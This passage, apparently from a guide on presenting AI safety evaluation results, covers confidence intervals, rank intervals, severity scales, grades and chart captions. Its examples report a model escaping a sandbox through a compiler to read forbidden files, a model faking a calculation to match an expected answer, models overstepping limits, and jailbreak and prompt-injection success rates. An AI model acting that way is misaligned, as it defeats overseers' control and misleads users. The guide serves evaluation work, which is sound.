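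Bowyer and colleagues consider Fisher's test too cautious for small samples, so a less conservative method might find slightly stronger evidence. However, Newcombe's interval for purchases minus leaks runs from −0.5 to 19 percentage points, which still includes zero. "Not significant" does not mean "equal" here, because the data are compatible with both almost no difference and a very large one.

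OpenAI's image-based tests combine text and images in disallowed requests and measure how often the model responds safely. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra generally improved on GPT-5.6 Sol and that "the regression on hate is not statistically significant". In that sentence, OpenAI mentions significance only for the loss, and a reader could easily conclude that nothing got worse. Suppose a model's safe responses fell from 97 to 93 out of 100. The interval for the change would run from a fall of 11 points to a rise of 2.5, so this fall would not be significant either, but the data would not be reassuring. A chart should show the interval for the change, and the designer should apply the same standard to gains and losses.

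### Many comparisons at once

Testing every pair of systems increases the risk of a false alarm. When no real differences exist, ten independent tests at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result. Tests of pairs from the same round are not independent, but the problem is similar. A scorecard with 20 systems has 190 pairs, so chance alone will usually produce a few significant differences.

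The Holm procedure corrects for multiple comparisons. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest of ten with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on. She stops at the first value that exceeds its threshold and claims no further differences. In the invented round she stops immediately, because the smallest p-value, 0.08, is above 0.005.

The correction requires more testing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 5% and 12%, the tester would need roughly 250 attempts of each type for a single planned comparison, and about 420 with the strictest of the ten thresholds. If only one comparison matters, such as whether a new version makes more unauthorised purchases than the old one, she should name it before testing so that she doesn't need the correction.

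### Repeated prompts

All these calculations assume that the attempts are independent. If the 50 purchase attempts were 10 scenarios run five times each, they contain less information than 50 separate scenarios, because an assistant that falls for a trap once is likely to fall for it again.

Bowyer and colleagues describe a common correction, the clustered standard error. It adds up the deviations from the average failure rate within each scenario, then squares each scenario's total, so failures concentrated in a few scenarios increase the uncertainty. Suppose that in 50 attempts, one scenario failed in all five of its runs, another failed once, and the rest never failed. The failure rate is 12%, with a usual standard error of 4.6 percentage points and a clustered one of 9.5. The estimate is then about as precise as one from 12 independent attempts.

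Even the clustered version is unreliable with so few scenarios. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size they tested. A simpler option is to count scenarios instead of runs. Two of the 10 scenarios failed at least once, which gives a Wilson interval of 5.7–51.0%. This interval is for the failure rate per scenario, not per run, and it is wide because the tester tried so few scenarios.

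The evaluator also has to decide whether the result concerns only the tasks tested or also others like them. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* calls performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they include uncertainty from the choice of questions. A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy.

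Running the same 10 purchase scenarios a thousand times would show almost exactly how often the assistant fails on them, but little about how it handles other purchases. If a chart's interval reflects only the variation between repeated runs, "failure rate on these 10 scenarios" is a suitable title. A chart titled "tendency to make unauthorised purchases" needs an interval that also includes uncertainty from the choice of scenarios. Even that wider interval is based on the assumption that the scenarios resemble a random sample of such situations, which is doubtful if one tester invented them all.

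### Judges and instructions

The usual interval also treats the judge as fixed. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured how much uncertainty this leaves out. He collected responses from four models to 36 AILuminate prompts and dropped three refusals, leaving 141 prompt-response pairs. Three judge models classified each pair as safe or unsafe. He varied the wording of the judges' instructions and the randomness of their output, and repeated every combination eight times, for 50,760 judgements.

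The judges agreed on most pairs, and 94% of their classifications were "safe". But disagreement over which responses were safe accounted for 43.9% of the total variance. The wording of the instructions and the randomness setting each contributed less than 5%. Ordinary intervals understated the standard error by 43%. They contained the true value 80% of the time, compared with 93% for intervals that included these sources of error.

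The exact share is uncertain. It rises to 87% with a different statistical model, one suited to rates near 0% or 100%. The study also used only three judges, and Messing treats his estimate for instruction wording as a lower bound. The practical result is more robust, because disagreement over particular responses remained one of the two largest sources of variance when he left out each judge in turn.

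More test cases do not remove a judge's errors, but more judges can reduce the uncertainty. Messing estimates that using three judges and three versions of the instructions would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of a single pass. The full experiment, at 120 times the cost, would cut it by only another 3%. Evaluators who cannot afford more judges for the whole test can try several on a small sample first. If the judges disagree, the chart can show one dot for each judge so readers do not mistake a narrow interval for agreement.

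Averaging over judges still does not show that they are right. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim that people make from success rates. "Assistant C failed on 9% of these requests and D on 15%" is descriptive. "D would fail more often on other requests of this kind" is inferential, and intervals and tests help to assess it. "D is less safe" is evaluative, and whether it holds depends on whether the requests and the definition of failure capture what people mean by safety.

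### From tests to rank intervals

A rank interval is the set of ranks that the data allow for an item. It suits league tables because a reader who sees "third" probably wants to know whether the item could as easily have been first. Mogstad, Romano, Shaikh and Wilhelm developed a general method, which Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024) describe in *csranks*, an article on free software for computing such intervals. For one item among p, with rank 1 for the highest value, the method works as follows:

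1. Compute the difference between the item and each of the others, with a standard error for each difference.
2. Simulate random errors many times, record the largest standardised difference each time, and find the value that 95% of these maxima stay below.
3. Use that value in place of 1.96 to draw an interval around each difference, so that all the intervals hold together in about 95% of repetitions.
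4. Count the items whose values are clearly higher, h, and those whose values are clearly lower, l.
5. The rank interval runs from h + 1 to p − l.

To cover the ranks of all items at once, the evaluator takes the maximum in step 2 over every pair. This produces wider intervals, which are necessary for a published league table. An interval for a single item is appropriate if someone chose that item in advance, for instance when a company checks its own product.

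The evaluator can also replace steps 1 to 3 with a set of tests, provided they control the risk of any false claim. Applying Fisher's test and the Holm procedure to the four assistants gives the following result, with rank 1 for the lowest failure rate:

| Assistant | Failures in 400 attempts | Rate | Clearly separated from | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 4% | C, D | 1–2 |
| B | 20 | 5% | D | 1–3 |
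| C | 36 | 9% | A, D | 2–3 |
| D | 60 | 15% | A, B, C | 4 |

D is last, and either A or B could be the safest. The p-value for B against C is about 0.04, which would be significant at the 5% level if this were the only comparison, but it misses the Holm threshold of 0.025. Ranking the four 1, 2, 3 and 4 would therefore claim much more than these 1,600 attempts support.

In the invented round, the tests do not separate any pair of failure types. For each type, h and l are both zero, so it could have any rank from 1 to 5. The data do not settle whether purchases rank above deletions, even though purchases had the highest rate and deletions the lowest.

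The simulation method would have given a false answer here if the evaluator had used textbook standard errors. The standard error for deletions is zero, so the method would treat their rate as exactly 0%. A rank interval computed for deletions alone would then contain only last place, even though it is based on just 30 attempts. The method assumes approximately normal errors, which requires large samples, so evaluators should use exact tests when categories have few or no failures.

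Chetverikov and colleagues also describe a version that works for samples of any size, but it is designed for polls in which each person chooses one party. It therefore fits failure types only if they all come from one sample and each case has at most one label. For example, a random sample of 200 real conversations might contain 30 privacy leaks, 15 unauthorised purchases and 5 pieces of dangerous medical advice. The comparison of leaks with purchases uses the probability of getting at least 30 heads in 45 tosses of a fair coin, which is about 2%. After the Holm correction, only the difference between leaks and medical advice is statistically significant. With a sample of this size, leaks could rank first or second in frequency, even though their count is twice that of purchases. Purchases could rank anywhere from first to third, and medical advice second or third.

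Ranks can also change for reasons these calculations don't cover. Messing cites work by Alzahrani and colleagues in which minor changes to the order of answers moved models by up to eight places on a knowledge benchmark. Huang and colleagues found that removing fewer than 10 of roughly 60,000 human votes changed the top model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Developers can exploit this instability by testing many variants and publishing only the best score. An interval around the published score does not correct for that selection, so the designer needs to know how many variants the developer tried.

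### How readers can misread an interval

The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes how often, over repeated samples, the method produces an interval that contains the true value. Bowyer and colleagues note that it is commonly misinterpreted as the probability that the true value lies inside one particular interval.

They propose a Bayesian credible interval instead, for which the common reading is correct, given a starting assumption about which rates are plausible. The same method can give the probability that one rate exceeds another. If all rates from 0% to 100% are equally plausible before testing, the invented results imply a probability of about 96.5% that the true purchase rate is higher than the true leak rate.

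That probability is easier to understand than a p-value of 0.10, but also easier to present as stronger evidence than it is. The evaluator chose the pair after seeing the results, and the starting assumption treats failure rates of 2% and 90% as equally likely. That assumption raises the estimated purchase rate from 12% to 13.5%, because it has more influence on an estimate from 50 attempts than on one from 200. A chart that uses such a probability should state the assumption and how many pairs the evaluator considered.

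Unlabelled error bars can also mislead, because a bar can show either a 95% interval or one standard error in each direction. For purchases, the textbook 95% interval extends 9.0 points on either side of the dot, while one standard error extends 4.6. A reader who mistook the shorter bar for a 95% interval could think the result about twice as precise as it is. In its table of fixed jailbreak tests, OpenAI states that the brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

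Readers may also mistake the interval for the spread of outcomes across tasks. The 5.6–23.8% interval is for the average purchase rate, and some individual scenarios could still fail every time. A label such as "95% interval for the average rate" prevents some of this confusion.

### Displays for uncertain results

| Display | What readers can see | When it is useful | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
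| Dot plot with intervals | Each rate and its sampling error | For a few categories or systems | Readers may use overlap as a test |
| Plot of differences | How far each system is from a reference, with an interval | When one comparison matters, such as new against old | It hides the rates themselves |
| Funnel plot | Which rates are unusual for their number of attempts | For many systems with unequal testing | It needs a meaningful overall rate |
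| Chart of rank intervals | Which ranks each system could hold | When readers expect a league table | It hides the size of the differences |
| Groups of items not separated | Which systems the tests cannot tell apart | As an addition to a dot plot | Groups can overlap |

A funnel plot places the number of attempts on the horizontal axis and the failure rate on the vertical axis. A line marks the overall rate, and two curves show how far results can be expected to vary from it by chance. The curves are far apart on the left, where samples are small, and get closer together towards the right. With the invented round's overall rate of 6.5%, the approximate 95% limits are 0–13.3% for 50 attempts, 2.1–10.9% for 120 and 4.1–8.9% for 400. All five failure types fall inside the limits, so purchases no longer look exceptional.

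The plot would still be a poor choice for publishing this round, because its overall rate combines separate sets of tasks. It would work better for 30 assistants that faced different numbers of requests from the same pool. But a point outside the curves shows only that an assistant's rate differs from the overall rate, not from its neighbour's.

The curves can also be too narrow if attempts are not independent. In Gray Swan's competition, the textbook interval for o3's 2.50 breaks per 100 chats extends only about 0.26 in each direction, because participants held almost 14,000 chats with it. But participants reused their methods and chose their own targets, so the true uncertainty must be larger.

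In the example of the four assistants, the test separated A from C but did not separate B from either one. No division into separate groups can show all three results. Putting A and B in a "safer" group and C in a "less safe" one, for example, would imply a difference between B and C that the test did not find. The designer can instead draw one bracket beside A and B and another beside B and C, with a note that the test did not separate assistants sharing a bracket.

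For the invented round, the best display is a dot plot in the test plan's order, with Wilson intervals and the counts printed beside them, and no ranks or brackets. The note can state that the tests did not show a difference between any two failure types, and that file deletion had only 30 attempts.

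## Handling severity levels, grades and combined scores

A failure rate counts every failure equally. If an AI office assistant gives a stranger one customer's home town and another customer's full address, both leaks add the same amount to the privacy-leak rate. To show the difference, an evaluator can give each failure a severity level, an ordinal label such as "minor", "moderate" or "severe". Evaluators often then turn the levels into numbers, add them up and convert the total into a grade. These steps require distances between levels, weights and cut-offs, which someone has to choose because the levels do not supply them.

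### Assigning a level

Levels should go to individual cases, because one failure type can include both trivial and grave ones. A rule for the office assistant could look like this:

| Level | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | The user can undo the damage within minutes, and it affects nobody else | The assistant orders a cable, and the user cancels the order |
| Moderate | The damage costs money or time, but someone can repair it fully | The assistant buys a printer that the user has to send back |
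| Severe | Nobody can undo the damage, or it puts another person at risk | The assistant gives a stranger a customer's home address |

The rule doesn't settle some cases. A customer's home town reveals little by itself, but it might be all a stalker who already knows the customer's name needs to find them. Two people should therefore rate the same cases separately and publish how often they agreed.

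Severity ratings depend heavily on the criteria used. For example, in the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes an outside partner's test of Fable 5.1 in a sandbox, an isolated environment the model was not supposed to leave. In one of thousands of trials, the model used a compiler outside the sandbox to retrieve files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated the severity as low because the model did not try to hide its actions, changed nothing outside the evaluation, used no hacking techniques and did not seem to be looking for weaknesses.

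These reasons concern what the model did. Anthropic also says that, in theory, someone could have used the same weakness to run arbitrary code, so a rule based on potential damage might have given the case a higher severity level. Either basis is defensible, but the evaluator should choose one before testing and apply it to every system. Otherwise she can rate one developer's incidents by actual damage and another's by potential damage.

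### What the order permits

Suppose systems A and B face the same 100 attempts. A has 10 minor and 2 severe failures, and B has 7 moderate ones. To get a single score for each system, the evaluator gives each severity level a number and adds up the numbers for that system's failures.

| Codes for minor, moderate and severe | Score for A | Score for B | Worse system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 16 | 14 | A |
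| 1, 5, 10 | 30 | 35 | B |
| 1, 5, 20 | 50 | 35 | A |

All three codings keep the levels in order, but they do not all rank the same system as worse. With minor failures coded as 1 and severe ones as 10, the systems' scores are equal when a moderate failure is coded as 30/7 (about 4.3). The ranking therefore depends on whether one moderate failure is worse than about four minor ones, which is a judgement about harm that further testing cannot settle.

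Some comparisons do hold under every coding. To find them, count the failures at each level or above:

| Failures at this level or above | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 12 | 7 |
| Moderate | 2 | 7 |
| Severe | 2 | 0 |

Call these counts N₁, N₂ and N₃, and the codes c₁, c₂ and c₃. The score can then be written as

score = c₁N₁ + (c₂ − c₁)N₂ + (c₃ − c₂)N₃.

The order of the levels guarantees only that c₁ and the two differences are positive. If one system's counts are at least as high as the other's in every row, and higher in at least one, it gets the worse score under any coding. Here A has the higher count in the first and third rows and B in the second, so either system can get the better score, depending on the coding. If B had only 2 moderate failures, its counts would be 2, 2 and 0, and A would score worse under any coding.

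Sampling error still applies to each row. Chance could easily produce a difference of two severe failures against none in 100 attempts. Coding severity as numbers makes this worse because the rarest failures usually get the largest numbers. With severe failures coded as 20, A's two severe cases account for 40 of its 50 points. One fewer severe case would lower A's score to 30 and reverse the ranking.

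The median does not depend on the codes, but it can be unhelpful. The median outcome over all 100 attempts is "no failure" for both systems. Among the failures alone, the median is minor for A and moderate for B, so A looks milder even though only A had severe failures.

Two failures at the same level can also differ greatly in harm. If "moderate" covers any loss between €100 and €10,000, B's seven failures could have cost anywhere from €700 to €70,000 in total. Where evaluators can measure the damage in money, hours or people affected, they should report that quantity as well as the level.

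A count of cases at or above a severity level is easier to interpret if readers can see an example of that level. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports how often the model misled users about the calculation behind an answer. The card prints one case, in which the model found that its result was not among the options, guessed the expected answer and presented a false calculation to support it. Cases of this kind that were at least as severe made up less than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored. The count uses only the order of the levels, and readers can judge how bad the example is.

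### Risk matrices

A risk matrix combines severity with likelihood. Its rows are bands of likelihood, its columns are bands of severity, and its cells are usually colored from green for low risk to red for high risk. Unlike a severity count, it can include failures that have not happened yet. But the bands discard most of the information about both quantities, so the matrix can rank a small risk above a much larger one.

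Take a matrix in which "medium" likelihood means a chance of 1% to 10% per run, and "medium" damage means €1,000 to €100,000. Multiplying the chance by the damage gives the expected damage per run for three failures:

| Failure | Chance per run | Damage | Cell (likelihood, damage) | Expected damage per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.1% | €1,100 | Medium, medium | €12.10 |
| Q | 0.9% | €90,000 | Low, medium | €810 |
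| R | 9.9% | €99,000 | Medium, medium | €9,801 |

The matrix ranks P above Q, although Q's expected damage is 67 times as large. It also treats P and R as equal, although they differ by a factor of 810.

Some matrices number the frequency and severity bands and multiply the two numbers. With three bands for each, a rare but catastrophic failure (1 × 3) and a common but trivial one (3 × 1) both score 3. If common failures tend to be mild and grave ones rare, many failures will get similar scores, and the matrix will be least useful for the most important decisions.

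A matrix can help a team discuss failures for which it has only rough guesses. Once the team has estimates, it can keep the information that the matrix's bands remove by plotting each failure's likelihood and damage on logarithmic axes, with uncertainty intervals. Expected damage is only one reasonable basis for ranking, because many people would accept frequent small losses to avoid one catastrophe.

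### Averages in Anthropic's behavioural audit

Anthropic's automated behavioural audit also combines how often a behaviour occurs with how bad it is. For the Opus 5 card, Anthropic had an AI investigator probe each model in about 3,200 simulated sessions, using each of about 1,600 scenario descriptions twice. A second AI model scored the transcripts on several dozen dimensions, such as fraud, reckless tool use and deceiving users, with a maximum score of 10. Anthropic charts the average score for each dimension with a 95% interval.

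The captions explain that lower numbers mean "a lower rate or severity of the measured behavior". A reader cannot tell which of the two changed. Assuming that the lowest score is 1, all of the following patterns give the same average:

| Transcripts that score above 1 | Score of each | Share of the 3,200 sessions | Average over all sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 288 | 2 | 9% | 1.09 |
| 72 | 5 | 2.25% | 1.09 |
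| 32 | 10 | 1% | 1.09 |

Two models can have the same average severity score when one often does something slightly wrong and the other does something terrible in one session out of a hundred. A chart of the share of sessions that score at least 2, at least 5 and at least 8 would show this difference, which a chart of averages would not.

The averages also depend on the choice of scenarios. The judge scores every transcript on every dimension unless a dimension structurally cannot apply, so even a conversation about personal finance gets a score for harmful sexual content. Suppose 100 of the 1,600 scenarios gave a model an opportunity for fraud and the rest scored 1 for fraud. If the average fraud score in those 100 rose from 2 to 3, the average over all scenarios would rise only from 1.06 to 1.13. Adding unrelated scenarios would lower the average without changing the model.

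Anthropic acknowledges that the absolute values are often difficult to interpret and that the scores are valuable mainly for comparing models. A chart of one model's scores across dimensions therefore should not rank its weaknesses. A model might score higher for fraud than for weapons simply because more of the scenarios involve fraud.

In many of the charts, the vertical axis ends well below 10. This keeps the bars in proportion, which an axis starting above zero would not, but it can make a difference of 0.1 on a 10-point scale fill much of the panel. If the axis showed the full scale, readers would hardly see the differences. Stating the full range beside each panel would help readers judge how large the differences are.

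The intervals would be too narrow if they were calculated as if both runs of each scenario were independent, and they do not cover errors by the only judge, Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was also one of the models being compared. If it favoured its own transcripts, the charts would understate Opus 5's lead over it on most dimensions.

When Anthropic's safety filters intervene, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers in place of Opus 5, and the combined system scores slightly worse on some dimensions of dangerous help. Anthropic still considers the combined system safer because Opus 4.8 is less capable and can give less effective help. At scores this low, it explains, dimensions such as chemical weapons uplift largely measure a model's willingness to help, not how severe the help would be. If Anthropic is right, labelling this axis "harm" would make the safer system look more harmful.

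### Later audits and rare events

Anthropic has since changed the audit. For Mythos 5.1, it added measures of sandbox escapes and motivated reasoning, and found slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than in Opus 5. Three weeks later, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) claimed the best audit scores of any model to date. By then the company had broadened its alignment testing to cover longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. Because the scores depend on the scenarios, a designer should not connect the numbers in successive cards with a trend line.

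The Japanese news site Mynavi News reports frequency and severity separately for Opus 5.5 in *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026). It says that in an audit of about 2,000 scenarios, attempts to overstep set limits fell by about 85% compared with Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The remaining attempts were all of low severity, and the model reported them itself. This tells readers more than a change in an average would, because it shows that the attempts became rarer and that none of those observed was serious.

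A good average score does not rule out rare catastrophic behaviour. If a model does something catastrophic in one session out of 10,000, an audit of 3,200 sessions has a 27% chance of including such a session. Even if it does, a single score of 10 raises the average by less than 0.003. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic says that outside evaluators caught recent incidents that its own evaluations missed. It also accepts that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of sessions to characterise well.

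One remedy is to put the failure rate and the worst case in separate columns:

| Model | Scenarios with a violation | Rate | Worst severity, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 of 300 | 2% | 9 |
| Second | 12 of 300 | 4% | 6 |

The first model is better in one column and worse in the other. An average would hide this, but readers of the table can decide which column matters more for their purpose. For example, a hospital might care most about the worst case, while a shop might care most about the rate.

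The worst case found can only get worse as testing continues. If each scenario has a 0.5% chance of producing a severity of 9, the chance of seeing at least one such case is 63% after 200 scenarios and 95% after 600. Worst cases are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same number of similar scenarios. The number of cases at severity 8 or above is a steadier measure because it does not depend on a single transcript.

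### Weights and compensation

Combining different failure types into one score requires weights, even if the evaluator never chooses any. The invented office assistant failed in 52 of 800 attempts, or 6.5%. That overall rate gives harmful instructions half the weight and purchases one-sixteenth, because those were their shares of the attempts. Suppose a second assistant faces the same tasks:

| | First assistant | Second assistant |
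|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions | 6% | 4% |
| False report of work done | 10% | 10% |
| Privacy leak | 5% | 5% |
| Unauthorised purchase | 12% | 20% |
| File deletion | 0% | 0% |
| Combined, weighted by attempts | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| Combined, equal weights | 6.6% | 7.8% |

The second assistant is better by 2 points on harmful instructions and worse by 8 on purchases. Its combined score is better only if harmful instructions get more than four times the weight of purchases. Weighting by attempts makes that ratio eight to one, which favors the second assistant, while equal weights favor the first. Choosing equal weights is also a value judgment, because it treats a 1-point change in any failure type as equally important.

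If one assistant had lower rates for every failure type, it would rank first under any weights, so the evaluator can check for this first. Where the rates conflict, she can use weights fixed before the test and publish the ratio of weights at which the ranking would change. Readers who prefer other weights can then see whether theirs would change the ranking. Sampling error can still make the ranking meaningless, since the two purchase rates correspond to only 6 and 10 failures in 50 attempts.

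Weighted averages also allow compensation, where a good result in one area offsets a very bad one in another. An assistant that handed out weapons instructions could improve its score by making fewer unwanted purchases. The evaluator can prevent this by setting a limit for each area, or by letting the worst area determine the overall result. The second method ignores all the other areas, so a system rated "high" in only one area gets the same result as a system rated "high" in all of them. Adding areas to the test can also worsen the overall result but never improve it.

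### Grades and their boundaries

Grades divide a score into bands. In version 1.0 of its AILuminate benchmark, MLCommons graded systems by the share of their responses that violated the benchmark's rules, and set most of the grade boundaries relative to a reference system. The last column shows the bands that would result if the reference system violated the rules in 2% of its responses.

| Grade | Rule | Violations if the reference rate is 2% |
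|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% of responses | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | 0.1–1% |
| Good | Half to 1.5 times the reference rate | 1–3% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 3–6% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | Above 6% |

These boundaries, like colour thresholds in a heat map, put rates of 1.1% and 2.9% in the same band and rates of 0.99% and 1.01% in different ones. The steps between grades also differ in size, so a chart that spaces the five grades evenly would wrongly suggest that the steps are equal.

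Even in a large test, chance can change the grade of a system near a boundary. A system with a true violation rate of 0.95% should get "Very Good" in this example, but with 12,000 independent prompts it would have a 29% chance of scoring above 1% and getting "Good". Printing its measured rate and interval beside the grade would show how close it was to the boundary.

Because most of the bands are relative, a grade can change when the reference system does. If a safer reference system with a violation rate of 1% replaced the current one, a system at 1.8% would drop from "Good" to "Fair" without behaving any differently, while one at 1.2% would stay "Good". Equal grades for two hazards also don't mean equal risk. If the reference system violated the rules in 1% of responses about violent crime and 4% of those about privacy, the same multiple would be a violation rate four times as high for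 privacy. The grades also count each violation once, so they don't show which hazard does more harm.

Formatting can also act as a grade. In a table of browser attacks, Anthropic prints the best score in each column in bold and underlines the second best. With the main safeguards off, attackers succeeded at least once in 7 of 110 scenarios against Opus 5 and in 10 of 110 against Fable 5.1. Anthropic underlines only the Opus 5 result, although chance could easily have reversed the order of the two. It does warn that the formatting does not account for the margin of error.

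### When the boundary lies inside the interval

When a label leads to a decision, its boundary needs a rule for uncertain results. For example, one of Anthropic's thresholds is AI doubling the pace of the company's research and development. Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a model it released in November 2026, that the model did not reach this threshold. The blogger thezvi disputed this in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing an estimated acceleration of 1.88 times (95% interval 1.62 to 2.28). The estimate was 2 or more in 32 of 100 repeated fits of the statistical model.

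Whether this result crosses the threshold depends on the rule. It does not cross if the point estimate has to reach 2, but it does if the developer has to rule out 2 with 95% confidence and cannot. The stricter rule makes sense when missing a real danger would be worse than taking needless precautions. A designer should draw the threshold as a line across the interval, because colouring the result green would hide the fact that the interval includes 2.

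The wording of the threshold also mattered, because it covers acceleration that Anthropic either observes or expects. According to thezvi, the company acknowledged the day after the release that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The label changed within a day while the measurement stayed the same. The evidence thezvi cites did not justify a confident claim to be below the threshold, but it did not show that the true value was above 2 either.

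### The same label in different areas

OpenAI's former scorecard rated models "low", "medium", "high" or "critical" in several risk areas. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, received "medium" for persuasion. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, traces how OpenAI reached that rating. The company had set thresholds in advance and compared the model's text and speech with human-made equivalents. Voice was rated low risk, while text "marginally" crossed into medium. OpenAI used the higher of the two ratings as the overall rating for persuasion.

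That is a cautious way to combine two results without weights. But a reader who sees only "medium" cannot know that one format scored low and the other barely crossed the boundary. Samadi argues that people may repeat the category more readily than the qualification. The boundary between low and medium did not decide whether GPT-4o could be released, because OpenAI's rules at the time let it release a model rated "medium" after safeguards but not one rated "high".

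OpenAI has since replaced this scheme. Samadi describes the current framework as having "high" and "critical" thresholds for biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches "high" needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches "critical" also needs them during development. Test results inform the decision, but OpenAI also relies on a general judgement of all the evidence, so outsiders have no formula to check.

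In this scheme, "high" in two areas means that the same kind of duty applies to both. The expected harm may differ, because each area has its own threshold and its own account of how harm could occur. A scorecard that showed both areas in the same colour would be accurate under the heading "safeguards required" but misleading under "level of danger".

Risk labels can also move in the opposite direction from test scores. In July 2026, Anthropic assessed the overall alignment risk of Opus 5 as "very low". In September, its card for Opus 5.5 put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low", although that model had better audit scores. These results can be consistent because the risk label depends on the model's capabilities and how widely people rely on it, as well as its average behaviour in simulated scenarios. A dashboard that used one colour scale for labels and scores would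 make them look like conflicting measurements of the same thing.

Company grades raise a similar difficulty. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, gives AI companies letter grades in its AI Safety Index. For the 2025 edition, it compared what seven companies had published about tests for dangerous capabilities. It described Anthropic's reporting as having a "high level of detail" in all four areas, and Google DeepMind's as "moderate" for biological and chemical risks and "high" for the other three. Meta's was "minimal" in the two areas where it reported tests, and DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had published nothing relevant.

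These labels rate how much a company discloses, and a company can disclose in great detail that its model is dangerous. Publishing nothing is a good reason for a poor transparency mark, but it does not show that the company's model is the most dangerous, and the model could even be harmless. The labels are also broad. On deception and misalignment, "high level of detail" covers both Anthropic's 30-page assessment and an outside evaluation that takes up parts of two pages in OpenAI's card.

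Averaging letter grades raises the coding problem again, because the result depends on the number assigned to each letter. With the usual American points, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, a company with one A and one F ties with a company that has two Cs. If the evaluator codes A, C and F as 95, 75 and 40 instead, the averages are 67.5 and 75, so the second company scores higher. Both scales keep the grades in order, but they differ in how much an excellent result in one area can offset a failure in another.

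### The case for a short verdict

Despite these problems, there is a serious argument for grades. A buyer choosing an office assistant cannot be expected to study several dozen audit dimensions, and a regulator must eventually allow or block a release. Samadi points out that no system card can reproduce the full record of a model's development and testing, so "public documents have to compress". If an evaluator offers no summary, a vendor or a journalist will probably write one with less care, as happened after MITRE declined to rank security products.

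A verdict can also keep an evaluator from excusing bad results. If she states before the test that a single severe failure will block a release, she cannot decide afterwards that the failure was unimportant. A full table of results without such a rule makes failures easier to excuse. This argument supports a label with a definite meaning, such as whether a system met a published standard. It gives much less support to a general "safety" grade, because nobody can say what decision a B should lead to.

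Samadi's condition for acceptable compression is that readers can reconstruct the main steps from the test to the claim. For a severity scorecard, this takes little space. Systems A and B from the earlier example could appear like this:

| System | Severe failures | Moderate or worse | Any failure | Release rule: no severe failure in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 12 | Not met |
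| B | 0 | 7 | 7 | Met |

A busy reader can find an answer in the last column, and the other columns show that B had more failures at the moderate level or above. This requires no codes or weights. The rule is still open to criticism because the Wilson interval for B's rate of severe failures runs from 0% to 3.7%. A developer who could not tolerate a rate of 1% would need a stricter test, with no severe failure in about 400 attempts.

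## Writing titles, captions and notes

People often copy charts and scorecards into slides, posts and news articles without the surrounding text, so the image itself should include anything a reader needs to interpret it. Talking Charts, a set of design guidelines from the University of Vienna, describes a study in which people had to work out the messages of charts after the titles and explanations had been removed. They often relied on minor cues such as labels, and arrived at vague or wrong messages.

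Many charts in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra have only a figure number as a caption. One of these charts shows attacks on planted targets, where Astra's rate was zero. OpenAI explains in the text that it ran this test without cyber safeguards and that the results do not describe normal use, but someone who copies the chart can easily lose both facts. The caption for Gray Swan's prompt-injection tests is much better. It gives the number and source of the attacks, the number of attempts allowed, the averaging method and whether higher or lower is better. But it omits that Astra had its safeguards on, which appears only in the text.

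Samadi (2026) explains in *Reading Tables in AI Safety Reports* that if a table shows only results with safeguards, readers may credit the model with safety that comes from the filters around it. He also discusses tests of Google DeepMind's Gemini in which attacks adapted to a defence did at least as well as unadapted ones in 16 of 24 combinations of attack and defence. A caption for an attack success rate should therefore state whether the attackers could adapt to the defence.

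| Information | Best place | Likely mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit counted | Title or axis label | Taking a rate per message for a rate per conversation |
| Denominator for each category | Beside the category's name or mark | Trusting a rate from 30 attempts as much as one from 400 |
| Rule of order | Line under the title | Taking the first category for the worst |
| Direction of "better" | Axis label | Taking a high rate of successful defence for a high failure rate |
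| Judge | Note | Taking an AI model's unchecked labels for established facts |
| Safeguards on or off | Name of each system | Comparing a bare model with one behind a filter |
| Unsupported comparisons | Title if possible, otherwise the note | Ranking failure types whose tests differed in difficulty |

### Two captions for one chart

Take the dot plot of the invented office assistant's failure rates, with 95% intervals and the failure types in the test plan's order. Suppose that an AI model judged the attempts and that the tester had switched off the external filters. A weak title and caption would be:

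> Unauthorised purchases are the assistant's biggest safety problem
>
> Failure rate by category, based on 800 attempts.

The caption is true, but it suggests that each rate comes from 800 attempts, when the one for purchases comes from 50. The title turns the highest observed rate into a claim about harm, although the tests did not separate purchases from any other failure type. A sound version would be:

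> How often an office assistant failed in five separate tests
>
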